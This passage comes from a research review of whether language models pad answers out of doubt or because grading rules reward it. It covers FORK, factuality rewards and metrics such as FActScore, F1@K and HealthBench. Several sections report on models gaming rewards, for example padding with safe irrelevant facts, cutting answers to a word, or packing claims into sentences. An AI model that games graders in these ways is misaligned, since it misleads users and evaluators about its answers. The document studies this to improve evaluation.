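The study also counts refusals as hallucinations. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions in one set and 692 of 3,610 in another, about 27% of the answers counted as hallucinations in each set. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris", so refusals could make length look like a better detector of falsehoods than it is. But they can't explain the whole result, because on TriviaQA Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 questions and the length of a single answer still scored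 0.729.

The grader can also create a link between length and error. ROUGE, an older grading method based on shared words, marks down long answers even when they are right. For example, if the reference answer is just "1813", it gives a low score to a full sentence stating that *Pride and Prejudice* came out in 1813. Without examples in the prompt, the length of Mistral's answers scored 0.908 as a detector of wrong answers when ROUGE was the grader, but 0.644 when GPT-4o-mini was.

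*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found a similar distortion across four models and four datasets. Length was competitive with other methods under word-overlap grading but came last when language models judged the answers. This conflicts with the better scores for length in *The Illusion of Progress*, which also used a language model as judge. The two studies used different prompts and models, and length may have varied more with correctness in one than in the other.

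The link between length and error is often stronger for longer responses. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, responses with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters and those without, 402. A predictor based on length alone scored 0.843, and adding confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised this only to 0.858.

Part of this may be only because longer responses make more claims. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's responses and 85% of the longest fifth. If each claim were equally likely to be false, making six times as many claims would be enough to produce that rise. The study's uncertainty measures showed no consistent dependence on length, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that doubt was making the responses long.

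### Hidden reasoning is not the visible answer

Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, which many products hide or summarise. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer traces signal wrong answers. Apple published the study, which was accepted at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

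One study tested six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten datasets. The length of a model's reasoning trace separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its stated confidence did, with an average difference of two or three percentage points at most. Adding the two signals together usually worked better than using either alone, so length held some information that the stated confidence left out.

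The researchers then tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation. They took 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty and compared right and wrong answers within each level. Trace length still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance at every level. This is evidence against the second row of the table, but it isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to how hard a question is for another model.

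GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token. That could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant without this division. The average score for trace length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after the variant. The division therefore doesn't seem to be responsible, although neither method changed the average by much.

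They concluded that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has learned to reason at length. However, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found length just as informative without that training. Its comparison includes two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and nothing else changed. The paper suggests that the format of the question matters more. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where answer lengths vary less.

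Devic and colleagues found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait", which seem a more direct sign of doubt than length, worked about as well as measuring length. But long traces contain more of every common word. In the Qwen3 study, a count of hedging words scored 0.807 for one model on mathematics, but only 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, after an adjustment for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) adjusted for both length and the particular problem. It found that hedging words were denser in traces that led to wrong answers on one task, but the result on another was inconclusive.

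Longer traces sometimes accompany higher scores. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a different signal, describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

None of this is direct evidence about padding. On a multiple-choice exam, a reasoning trace of thousands of words can end in a single letter. If the grader reads only that letter, the model gets no credit for other answers it considered, so a long trace can help the score only by leading to a better answer. Doubt might well lengthen the trace without lengthening the visible answer.

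### Did the hedge fail, or were the questions harder?

The verbose answers in verbosity compensation had lower recall. This could be because listing candidate answers doesn't work, or because the verbose answers were to harder questions.

Suppose a model answers easy questions concisely, with a recall of 80%, and lists several candidates on hard ones, which raises its recall there from 20% to 30%. Its verbose answers then score 50 points below its concise ones, even though listing candidates helped. The gap in recall therefore can't show whether hedging helps. The test that cut off Llama 3 8B's answers is better evidence because it compares versions of the same answer. In that test, the extra words added very little.

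If difficulty decided which answers were verbose, different models should be verbose on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report this overlap, but it can be calculated from their cascade, whose final answer is verbose only if both models' answers were. The table compares the actual overlap, averaged over the five datasets, with the overlap expected if the two models' verbosity were unrelated. The last column shows the largest overlap possible given how often each model was verbose.

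| Pair of models | Expected if unrelated | Actual | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and GPT-4o | 15.1% | 16.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.3% | 10.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 11.6% | 18.2% |

The overlap is above chance for all three pairs, but only slightly for the first and well short of the maximum for the others. Something about the questions does affect wordiness. It may be difficulty, or just that some answers are awkward to give in three tokens. But much of the wordiness is specific to the model, which weakens the case for difficulty as a fixed property of the question. If a question is hard for one model and easy for another, "difficulty" and "this model's doubt" are nearly the same thing, and these figures can't separate them. They also can't rule out that each model has its own habits of phrasing.

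### When length inflates the measure of doubt

Another problem is that some measures of doubt automatically rise with length. The simplest is based on the probability a model assigns to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 73% and a twelve-token answer 28%. The longer answer looks more doubtful even though each token was equally probable. Santilli and colleagues found that several measures of uncertainty correlated significantly with length, some positively and some negatively.

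Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which has an inconsistent relationship with length even though it averages over tokens. In *The Illusion of Progress*, its correlation with length was 0.841 for Llama and −0.423 for Mistral, so Mistral's longer answers looked more certain. A correlation that changes direction between two similar models is weak evidence that doubt generally makes models wordy.

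Repeated answers to a question can also vary more when they are longer, because two paragraphs can reach the same conclusion with different wording and details. Comparing meaning rather than wording reduces this effect but may still count differences in detail. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by extracting only the final answer from each of five responses and measuring how much those answers disagree, treating "26" and "26.00" as the same. Across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, this disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones with scores between 0.643 and 0.799. Researchers could use the same measure to check whether models write more on questions where their answers disagree.

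Another precaution is to compare only responses of similar length. *U-Space* did this with three newer reasoning models by sorting their outputs into ten groups by length. The score for length alone necessarily fell, from 0.686 to 0.524, because length barely varies within a group. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) used a similar fall, to between 0.500 and 0.530, to confirm that its length matching had worked.

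Among the other measures in *U-Space*, predictive entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, lost only 0.015 when responses were matched by length, while a more elaborate method called TokUR lost 0.094. Some measures of doubt therefore detect errors that length misses, while others work partly because they track length. Matching by length doesn't control for difficulty, however, because two responses of the same length may answer questions that differ greatly in difficulty.

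*The First Token Knows* (2026) comes close to testing the mechanism Zhang and colleagues proposed, that a model with low confidence starts with a safe word and then has to keep writing. It compares the length of short answers with a confidence score based on how each answer starts. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models, so less confident answers were slightly longer. The correlation almost disappeared, to between −0.02 and −0.04, after adjusting for whether the answer was right. On TriviaQA, the adjusted correlation was still as strong as −0.18 for one model.

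If doubt directly lengthened answers, the less confident of two wrong answers should still tend to be longer. On PopQA there was hardly any sign of this. The answers were all short, though, which leaves little room for a strong correlation.

### Holding the question fixed

Comparing several answers to the same question is the simplest way to control for its difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems a model got right only some of the time, its wrong answers were longer than its right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

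Difficulty can't explain a difference in length between answers to the same problem. But the comparison doesn't show whether the model was less sure in the runs that went wrong, or made an early mistake and used thousands of tokens trying to correct it. These responses also consist mostly of reasoning, so they are weak evidence about the length of the final answer.

To show that doubt causes length, researchers have to change the doubt. One way is steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), the pattern was associated with confidence in an answer. Steering towards confidence shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0%, depending on the model, with a slight loss of accuracy. Steering away from confidence lengthened responses by 2,511 tokens when applied at provisional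 answers during the reasoning, and by 370 tokens when applied at final answers.

This is the best evidence here that doubt can lengthen a model's reasoning. The questions and the grader stayed the same, so neither difficulty nor a new incentive can explain the difference.

*The Value Axis* (2026) provides the nearest equivalent for text that a user would read. It steers models along a direction that reflects whether they are on the right track. On coding problems, steering towards "not on the right track" produced longer solutions with rambling comments about the thought process, while steering the other way produced fewer lines and comments. The rambling comments look a lot like padding, and they appeared even though the problems hadn't changed.

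The steering direction may represent something broader than doubt, however, such as a general style of careful or casual work. The confident solutions also had fewer type hints, which label the kind of data that a piece of code expects, and it isn't obvious why confidence should affect those. The result supports the middle form of the hypothesis, that doubt lengthens answers, at least for code. It doesn't support the strong form, because the experiment didn't test whether the extra text would have earned a better score.

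Supplying the missing fact would be a more natural way to remove doubt. *Thinking in a Crowd* did something similar, but its measure of length included the model's reasoning. In a cleaner version, researchers would ask the model each question once alone, once with the fact in the prompt, and once with an irrelevant passage of the same length, to control for the effect of the added text. They would measure only the final answer and count the claims that the question didn't call for. If the model made just as many of those claims when given the fact, doubt could not be the reason for them.

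## Does padding shrink when false and needless content costs points?

Training copies of one model under different grading rules and comparing their answers is the most direct way to test whether the rules cause padding. Ryu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with the same 7-billion-parameter model that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. The model padded much less when padding lowered its score. Other researchers have penalized only false content, and their models often learned to leave out much of what the user had asked for.

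### How FORK scores an answer

Ryu and colleagues call their reward FORK. A language model first splits an answer into units of about one sentence each. It drops greetings, headings and transitions, so they are not penalized.

A grader then finds the units that address each criterion in the rubric. Every criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally. If $K_j$ units address criterion $j$, and $m_{ji}$ is 1 when unit $i$ is one of them and 0 otherwise, the unit's total credit is

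$$c_i = \sum_{j:\,K_j>0} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

The grader next chooses a threshold for that particular answer, and a unit counts as necessary if its credit reaches the threshold. The grader's instructions also include removing any unit that repeats an earlier one, a step missing from the paper's formulas.

Suppose someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and what to take. The rubric gives half the points for confirming the link and half for suggesting antihistamines. One model suggests antihistamines three times.

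| Sentence | Credit | Necessary if the threshold is 0.50? | Necessary if it is 0.25 and repeats are removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies can cause a cough. | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| An antihistamine can help. | 0.33 | no | yes |
| Antihistamines often relieve this kind of cough. | 0.33 | no | no |
| You could try an antihistamine. | 0.33 | no | no |

With the higher threshold, even the first mention of antihistamines counts as unnecessary. The grader can't distinguish repetition from a useful list by credit alone, because three sentences naming different medicines would also get a third of a point each if they all addressed one criterion. The grader is therefore instructed to set a lower threshold when a question calls for several items.

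In a separate step, the grader checks whether each unit is factually correct, and one error is enough for a unit to fail. Let $N_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is necessary and $C_i$ be 1 if it is correct. For an answer with $n$ units, strict precision is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

FORK combines this with $R$, the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

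When $\beta$ is 1, precision and coverage count equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to coverage. All four sentences in the example are true and together satisfy both criteria, so a reward for coverage alone gives them full marks. FORK gives them 0.40 with the higher threshold and 0.67 with the lower one. The first two sentences on their own would score 1.

This formula makes it hard to compensate for low precision with high coverage, or the reverse. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, the trained model had slightly higher precision, at 55.3%, but its coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

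FORK judges whether a sentence is necessary by the rubric. A true sentence that would help the reader but addresses no criterion gets zero credit and always counts as unnecessary. FORK can therefore teach a model to drop useful information that the rubric's writer didn't think of.

### The medical results

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and tested it on another 1,391. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B graded the answers during training, and GPT-5.4 graded them in the test. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

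| Reward used in training | Coverage | Strict precision | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
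| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| General criteria for each sentence | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In the abstract, the win rate improves from 10.6% to 68.0% over the "original recall-based reward", but 10.6% is the win rate of OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training. The standard reward's win rate was 3.1%.

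The standard reward nearly quadrupled the length of the answers, adding 6,763 characters on average. FORK added 1,101, which is 84% less. If all sentences are about equally long, roughly 1,200 of the characters added by the standard reward were both true and needed, compared with about 750 of those added by FORK. By this estimate, the standard reward taught the model to include more useful content, but more than four-fifths of the text it added was needless or false.

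One of the paper's examples is a question about coughing and allergies. The model trained with FORK answered it once, but the model trained for coverage answered it, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and then began again with a section of additional notes. It signed off twice more before the text broke off mid-sentence, presumably at the 2,000-token limit.

GPT-5.4 also rated the answers from 1 to 7. FORK's answers scored higher for completeness than those from the standard reward (5.73 against 5.34), although they satisfied slightly fewer criteria. They scored 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 for the standard reward and 4.90 for the original model. FORK therefore prevented most of the drop in factual correctness that came with the standard reward, but it did not make the model more accurate than the original.

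The size of the penalties may explain this. In a sample of 40, the original model's answers contained about 18 units on average, and an average criterion was worth about 4% of the coverage score. From these averages, one more useless sentence would lower the FORK reward by about 0.005, while a true, needed sentence that satisfied another criterion would raise it by about 0.041. A sentence would therefore be worth adding if it had more than about a 12% chance of being the second kind. Even a false sentence would raise the reward by about 0.028 if the grader still counted the criterion as satisfied. An unsure model could still gain by guessing under FORK, though it would no longer gain by adding arbitrary sentences.

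The results on science questions are similar but less pronounced. The standard reward lengthened answers from 2,673 characters to 4,453, while FORK with $\beta$ at 1.25 kept them to 3,038. FORK's win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% for the standard reward. On ResearchQA, a separate science benchmark, the gain in win rate came with a drop in coverage from 64.4% to 58.9%.

This evidence all comes from one small model, and language models wrote the rubrics and did the grading. The win rates also depend on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used those from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which require the judge to rate conciseness before giving an overall verdict. With different instructions, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8%, but Ryu and colleagues did not retest the coverage rewards with them, so the 3.1% win rate might be higher with a judge that gives less weight to length. Cut-off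 answers may also have caused some of those losses.

### Why two extra criteria barely helped

Ryu and colleagues tried a simpler solution. They penalized padding and errors by adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. Answers were only 8% shorter than with the standard reward, and the win rate rose from 3.1% to 4.3%.

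For one thing, the two criteria had little weight. Two criteria of ordinary weight, added to about 26 existing ones, would make up about 7% of the reward. A model that failed both could more than make up the loss by satisfying three others.

The criteria were also all-or-nothing, so once an answer has failed the first one, more padding doesn't lower its score further. The training method makes this worse, because the model learns from a comparison of 16 answers to the same question. If all 16 contain some padding, they all fail, and the criterion doesn't favor the least padded one.

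Judging the same two qualities sentence by sentence worked much better, raising strict precision to 47.7% and cutting the average answer to 4,312 characters. In that version, a model's score rises with each needless sentence it removes. But the researchers also increased the weight on precision to match coverage, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the finer scoring.

Ryu and colleagues also tried the reweighting that Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested. They had a language model increase the weight of existing criteria for what an answer should avoid, but the answers stayed almost as long as before and strict precision fell slightly. A rubric may have a criterion against one dangerous treatment but none against repetition or irrelevant advice, and giving that criterion more weight won't make the answer shorter.

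Writing separate precision criteria for each question did not solve the problem either. Ryu and colleagues tried criteria set before training and criteria rewritten throughout it. With both, the model's answers averaged about 6,700 characters, much longer than with the two general tests applied to each sentence. Perhaps the model can still pad in ways that a list of specific faults doesn't cover.

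For the overall preference reward, the grader compared the whole answer with the original model's, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. This kept answers about as short as FORK did and produced nearly the same win rate, but rubric coverage was five points lower. Scoring individual sentences therefore wasn't essential for preventing padding, and its main advantage over this simpler comparison was higher coverage.

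### When answers say too little

*From Refuse to Richness* compared a reward that penalizes only unsupported content with a mixed reward, using two small models and changing nothing else. The first reward gave an answer 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward gave 50% of its weight to support, 40% to covering a list of key points, and 10% to beating an answer from the original model.

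| Model and reward | Factual sentences | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 16.0 | 21.4% | 45.9% |
| Support only | 11.7 | 41.2% | 33.4% |
| Coverage only | 36.0 | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| Mixed | 24.9 | 27.3% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 19.4 | 20.6% | 36.4% |
| Support only | 8.6 | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| Coverage only | 34.5 | 14.9% | 52.8% |
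| Mixed | 17.8 | 38.2% | 46.1% |

In early runs with the DeepSeek model, support-only training shortened answers so much within a few steps that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The figures in the table come from runs with this penalty.

Much of the apparent gain in reliability came from making fewer claims. On FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies a source document with each question, the DeepSeek model cut its answers from about 18 factual sentences to 7, and the share of fully supported answers rose from 37% to 76%. If each sentence had stayed as reliable as before, the shorter length alone would have raised that share to about 67%. This is the weak form of the hypothesis in reverse, with fewer claims leading to fewer errors.

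After training with the mixed reward, the DeepSeek model's answers had higher coverage and better support, with slightly fewer factual sentences. Qwen's answers grew by more than half under the same reward, perhaps because the reward did not directly penalize true but needless sentences.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in a 14-billion-parameter model. When the factual part of the reward measured only whether claims were true, precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other benchmarks, judges preferred the trained model's answers only 36.8% and 15.3% of the time. But recall didn't fall on those two, so measuring only truthfulness doesn't always make answers less complete.

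Adding a checklist of facts that the original model could state correctly brought recall on LongWiki back to 68.1% while keeping precision at 55.2%. With the checklist alone, precision fell to 42.4%, slightly below its starting level.

Another way to keep useful content is to penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) combines such a penalty with a reward of 1 for an answer with no errors and 0 for anything else. The penalty is meant to preserve good answers the model could already give, since the reward gives no credit for detail.

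### True facts about something else

A reward for accuracy can also produce padding, depending on its formula. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for precision alone. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, and its supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although the paper warns that rewarding factuality alone leads to much shorter answers. The trained model's answers were less relevant, and a judge preferred them to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

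The reward in that experiment was $S/(T+1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number. The extra 1 prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. One true claim scores 0.50 and ten score 0.91. Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected reward when

$$\frac{S+p}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

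A claim is therefore worth adding whenever its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score, even if it is irrelevant to the question. This favours facts the model is very sure of.

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This fits the strong form of the hypothesis well, because the model apparently knew little about Wildes, and true statements about a related subject protected its score. However, this is only one example, and the researchers do not report how often this happened when the model knew more about the subject.

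An explicit reward for detail made the problem worse. The number of supported claims rose to 38.3 and precision to 74.5%, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Rewarding relevance instead of detail raised the win rate to 54.4%, with 29.0 supported claims and 68.1% precision. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the detail and relevance rewards as a way to prevent overly short responses, but in these results the relevance reward did more to keep answers useful.

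In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published results of five factuality training methods, including this one. None of the results fully replicated. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, almost none of the improvements over the original model were statistically significant.

One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But its answers averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. FAITH's training examples had short reference answers, and the model learned to reply in a word or so even when asked for a biography. Another method, KnowRL, also used a reward designed for short questions, but its biographies grew slightly longer and their precision fell to 28.1%.

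Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from their version of Chen and colleagues' method. They link this to the reward, which gives credit for such claims. But 36% was the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers, which went up to 46%. The reward allows such padding, but the comparison doesn't show that it added any. The reproduction also used only a tenth of the original training, which might be too little for the problem to develop.

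### Does the padding appear where the model is unsure?

Ryu and colleagues' comparison suggests that doubt alone doesn't explain padding. All the trained models started from the same original model, with the same knowledge, and saw the same medical questions, but answers were 2.6 times as long under the standard reward as under FORK. The reward must have caused most of that difference, although doubt could still affect which questions get the most padding.

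The published averages don't show whether FORK removed padding equally from answers the model knew and answers it was guessing at, or mostly from the guesses, because either could produce the same average length. Ryu and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence. Researchers could measure it before training by how often repeated answers to a question disagree. They could then compare how much the standard reward lengthens answers to questions with high and low disagreement, and how much of that growth FORK prevents in each group.

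FORK also penalizes both false and needless content. Training one copy of the model with only the correctness check and another with only the necessity check would separate the two effects. The correctness check alone should remove much of the padding if most of it is doubtful guesses, whereas only the necessity check should make much difference if it is safe facts like those about immigration law. Researchers would still need to measure the model's doubt about the user's question, because a model can be unsure of the answer and completely sure of every sentence it uses as padding.

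## Measuring coverage, precision and length together

FORK combines coverage and strict precision into a training reward, and evaluators can use the same two quantities to compare finished answers. Some evaluators use factual precision instead of strict precision, or subtract points for length, and the choice can change which of two answers scores higher.

Suppose someone asks what to check before buying a used car, and an expert has listed ten points that a good answer should include. Answer A makes 8 claims in 900 characters, and answer B makes 30 claims in 6,000. Covering each point takes one true claim.

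| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted points covered | 6 | 9 |
| True claims that cover no wanted point | 1 | 15 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
| Characters per wanted point covered | 150 | 667 |

A buyer standing next to the car would probably prefer A. Someone about to spend their savings might put up with B for its three extra points, if they could spot its six false claims.

### Coverage

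Li and colleagues define coverage, or recall, as

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{I}[f \in C]$$

where $F$ is the set of correct facts that a good answer should contain, $C$ is the set of claims in the answer, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.90. Extra text never lowers this score, so the way to game it is to write down everything that might be on the list.

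Li and colleagues treat the ideal list as impossible to observe directly. In practice, evaluators use a substitute, such as an expert's rubric, and an answer gets no credit for a useful fact that the expert forgot.

Plain recall also gives a check for crash damage the same credit as a check for a spare wheel. Importance-weighted recall, the measure that Jafari and colleagues applied to long answers, gives each fact a weight $w_f$:

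$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{f \in F} w_f\,\mathbb{I}[f \in C]}{\sum_{f \in F} w_f}$$

Suppose two of the ten points are essential and weigh 4 each, while the other eight weigh 1 each, for a total of 16. If A covers both essential points and four others, it earns 12. If the one point B misses is essential, B also earns 12, and the two answers tie at 0.75. Weighting reduces the credit for minor points, but the score still doesn't penalize length. A model that can't tell which facts the evaluator considers essential still does best by including them all.

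### Factual precision and strict precision

The best-known measure of factual precision is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits an answer into short "atomic" facts, and a checker looks for support for each one in a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share with support. In Li and colleagues' notation,

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{I}[c \text{ is true}]$$

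A scores 7 out of 8, or 0.875, and B scores 24 out of 30, or 0.80. A model can raise this score by saying less, since an answer with a single safe claim scores 1. It can also raise the score by skipping hard questions, because FActScore averages only over the questions the model answers.

Another way is to add safe statements. If B added 30 of them, such as that cars need regular servicing, 54 of its 60 claims would be true. Its score would rise to 0.90 and overtake A's, although B would have corrected none of its errors. The strong form of the hypothesis describes this kind of padding, true text that protects a score.

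Strict precision, the share of claims that are both true and needed, prevents this. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.30, and adding the 30 extra true claims to B would halve its score to 0.15. Comparing strict precision with factual precision also helps show whether an answer's surplus text is guesswork or filler. Doubtful guesses tend to lower both, while safe filler lowers strict precision but maintains or raises factual precision. In B, 15 of the 21 claims that cover no wanted point are true, so most of its surplus is filler.

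If the evaluator counts sentences instead of claims, a model can still game strict precision by packing several claims into one sentence. Suppose B puts its 21 surplus claims into seven long sentences. It then has 16 sentences, nine of them true and needed, and its strict precision rises from 0.30 to 0.56 with no change in content.

Some definitions of precision count only the claims that bear on the list. Li and colleagues use one as part of a training reward. A grader labels each fact on a checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it, and precision is the number of consistent facts divided by the total number of consistent and contradicted facts. B is consistent with nine of the ten facts, so it can contradict at most one, and its precision can't fall below 0.90 however many false claims it makes about other things. Li and colleagues recognise this gap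 and use a separate truthfulness reward to cover claims that are not on the checklist.

Results also depend on whether an evaluator counts errors per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

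For a rough estimate of how many more claims this might take, we can read the first figure as a 23% fall in the share of false claims and assume that GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per response, each with a 5% chance of being false. GPT-5.5 would then have to make about 25 claims per response for the share of responses with an error to fall by only 3%.

### Combining coverage with precision

The usual way to combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

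$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

B scores higher with factual precision (0.85 to 0.71), but A scores higher with strict precision (0.67 to 0.45). Both versions use the same coverage, so the ranking reverses only because they treat B's 15 true but unneeded claims differently.

The packing trick changes the result here too. If B's surplus were squeezed into seven sentences, B would score 0.69 and narrowly beat A. The result also depends on how precision and coverage are weighted. With the more general $F_\beta$ that FORK uses, B overtakes A under strict precision once $\beta$ is above about 1.9.

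F1@K avoids the need for a list of wanted points. Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2024 together with SAFE, a method that uses a language model and Google searches to check each claim in a long answer. The evaluator picks a number $K$ of true claims that a reader would want. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones,

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

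With $K$ at 20, A's recall is 7 out of 20, or 0.35. B's recall is 1 because it has more than 20 true claims. B scores 0.89 and A scores 0.50.

The result depends on $K$. When an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(S+N+K)$. A scores 0.93 if $K$ is 7 but 0.875 if $K$ is 8. B scores 0.89 in both cases, so A scores higher only if the reader wants seven true claims or fewer. Wei and colleagues used values of 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of facts in the answers they collected. At 64, A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.51. A high $K$ suits someone who wants a full encyclopedia entry, but it gives a good short answer a very low score.

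The obvious way to game F1@K is to add easy true claims until the answer has $K$ of them. SAFE partly prevents this by leaving some claims out of the count as irrelevant. If it left out every unneeded true claim in the two answers, B would still score higher at $K = 20$, though only by 0.51 to 0.44. SAFE doesn't penalize an answer for the claims it leaves out, and much padding is relevant anyway. For example, how cars lose value over time is relevant to a used-car buyer, even if it isn't something to check.

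### A length allowance from 2003

Evaluators faced this problem long before chatbots. In 2003 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included questions such as "What is a golden parachute?" Ellen Voorhees, who ran the question-answering track, described how assessors listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain and marked each one as vital or merely acceptable. Recall was the share of the vital nuggets that the system's answer contained.

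The assessors didn't count claims to measure precision, because they had no reliable way of dividing an answer into claims. They used length instead. An answer with $r$ vital nuggets and $a$ acceptable ones had an allowance of 100 characters for each, not counting spaces. If $L$ is the length of the answer,

$$P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le 100(r+a) \\[4pt] \dfrac{100(r+a)}{L} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

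The final score was $F_\beta$, with $\beta$ at 5 in 2003 and at 3 in later years. If all ten points about the car are vital and every character counts toward length, A has an allowance of 600 characters and uses 900, so its precision is 0.67. B has an allowance of 900 and uses 6,000, so its precision is 0.15. When $\beta$ is 5, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.60. When $\beta$ is 3, they are practically tied, with A at 0.61 and B at 0.60. If a sixth of the characters in each answer are spaces, and these are left out of the count, B moves ahead again, by 0.64 to 0.62.

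This allowance has the advantage of growing with the useful content, so an answer with twenty real nuggets can be twice as long as one with ten. But the formula doesn't measure whether the rest of the answer is true. A false statement lowers the score only by adding length, and doesn't lower it at all if the answer is still within its allowance. A system could exploit this by writing its nuggets as terse fragments and using the spare room for guesses.

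### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

The most widely used length correction today comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. OpenAI researchers developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for an open-source testing toolkit. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, and the model being tested writes the next reply. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus keeps only the grading criteria that several physicians agreed on.

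OpenAI selected the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 236 consultations about care, 147 research questions and 142 writing tasks such as patient leaflets. In 191 of the 525 cases, the clinician was trying to make the model fail.

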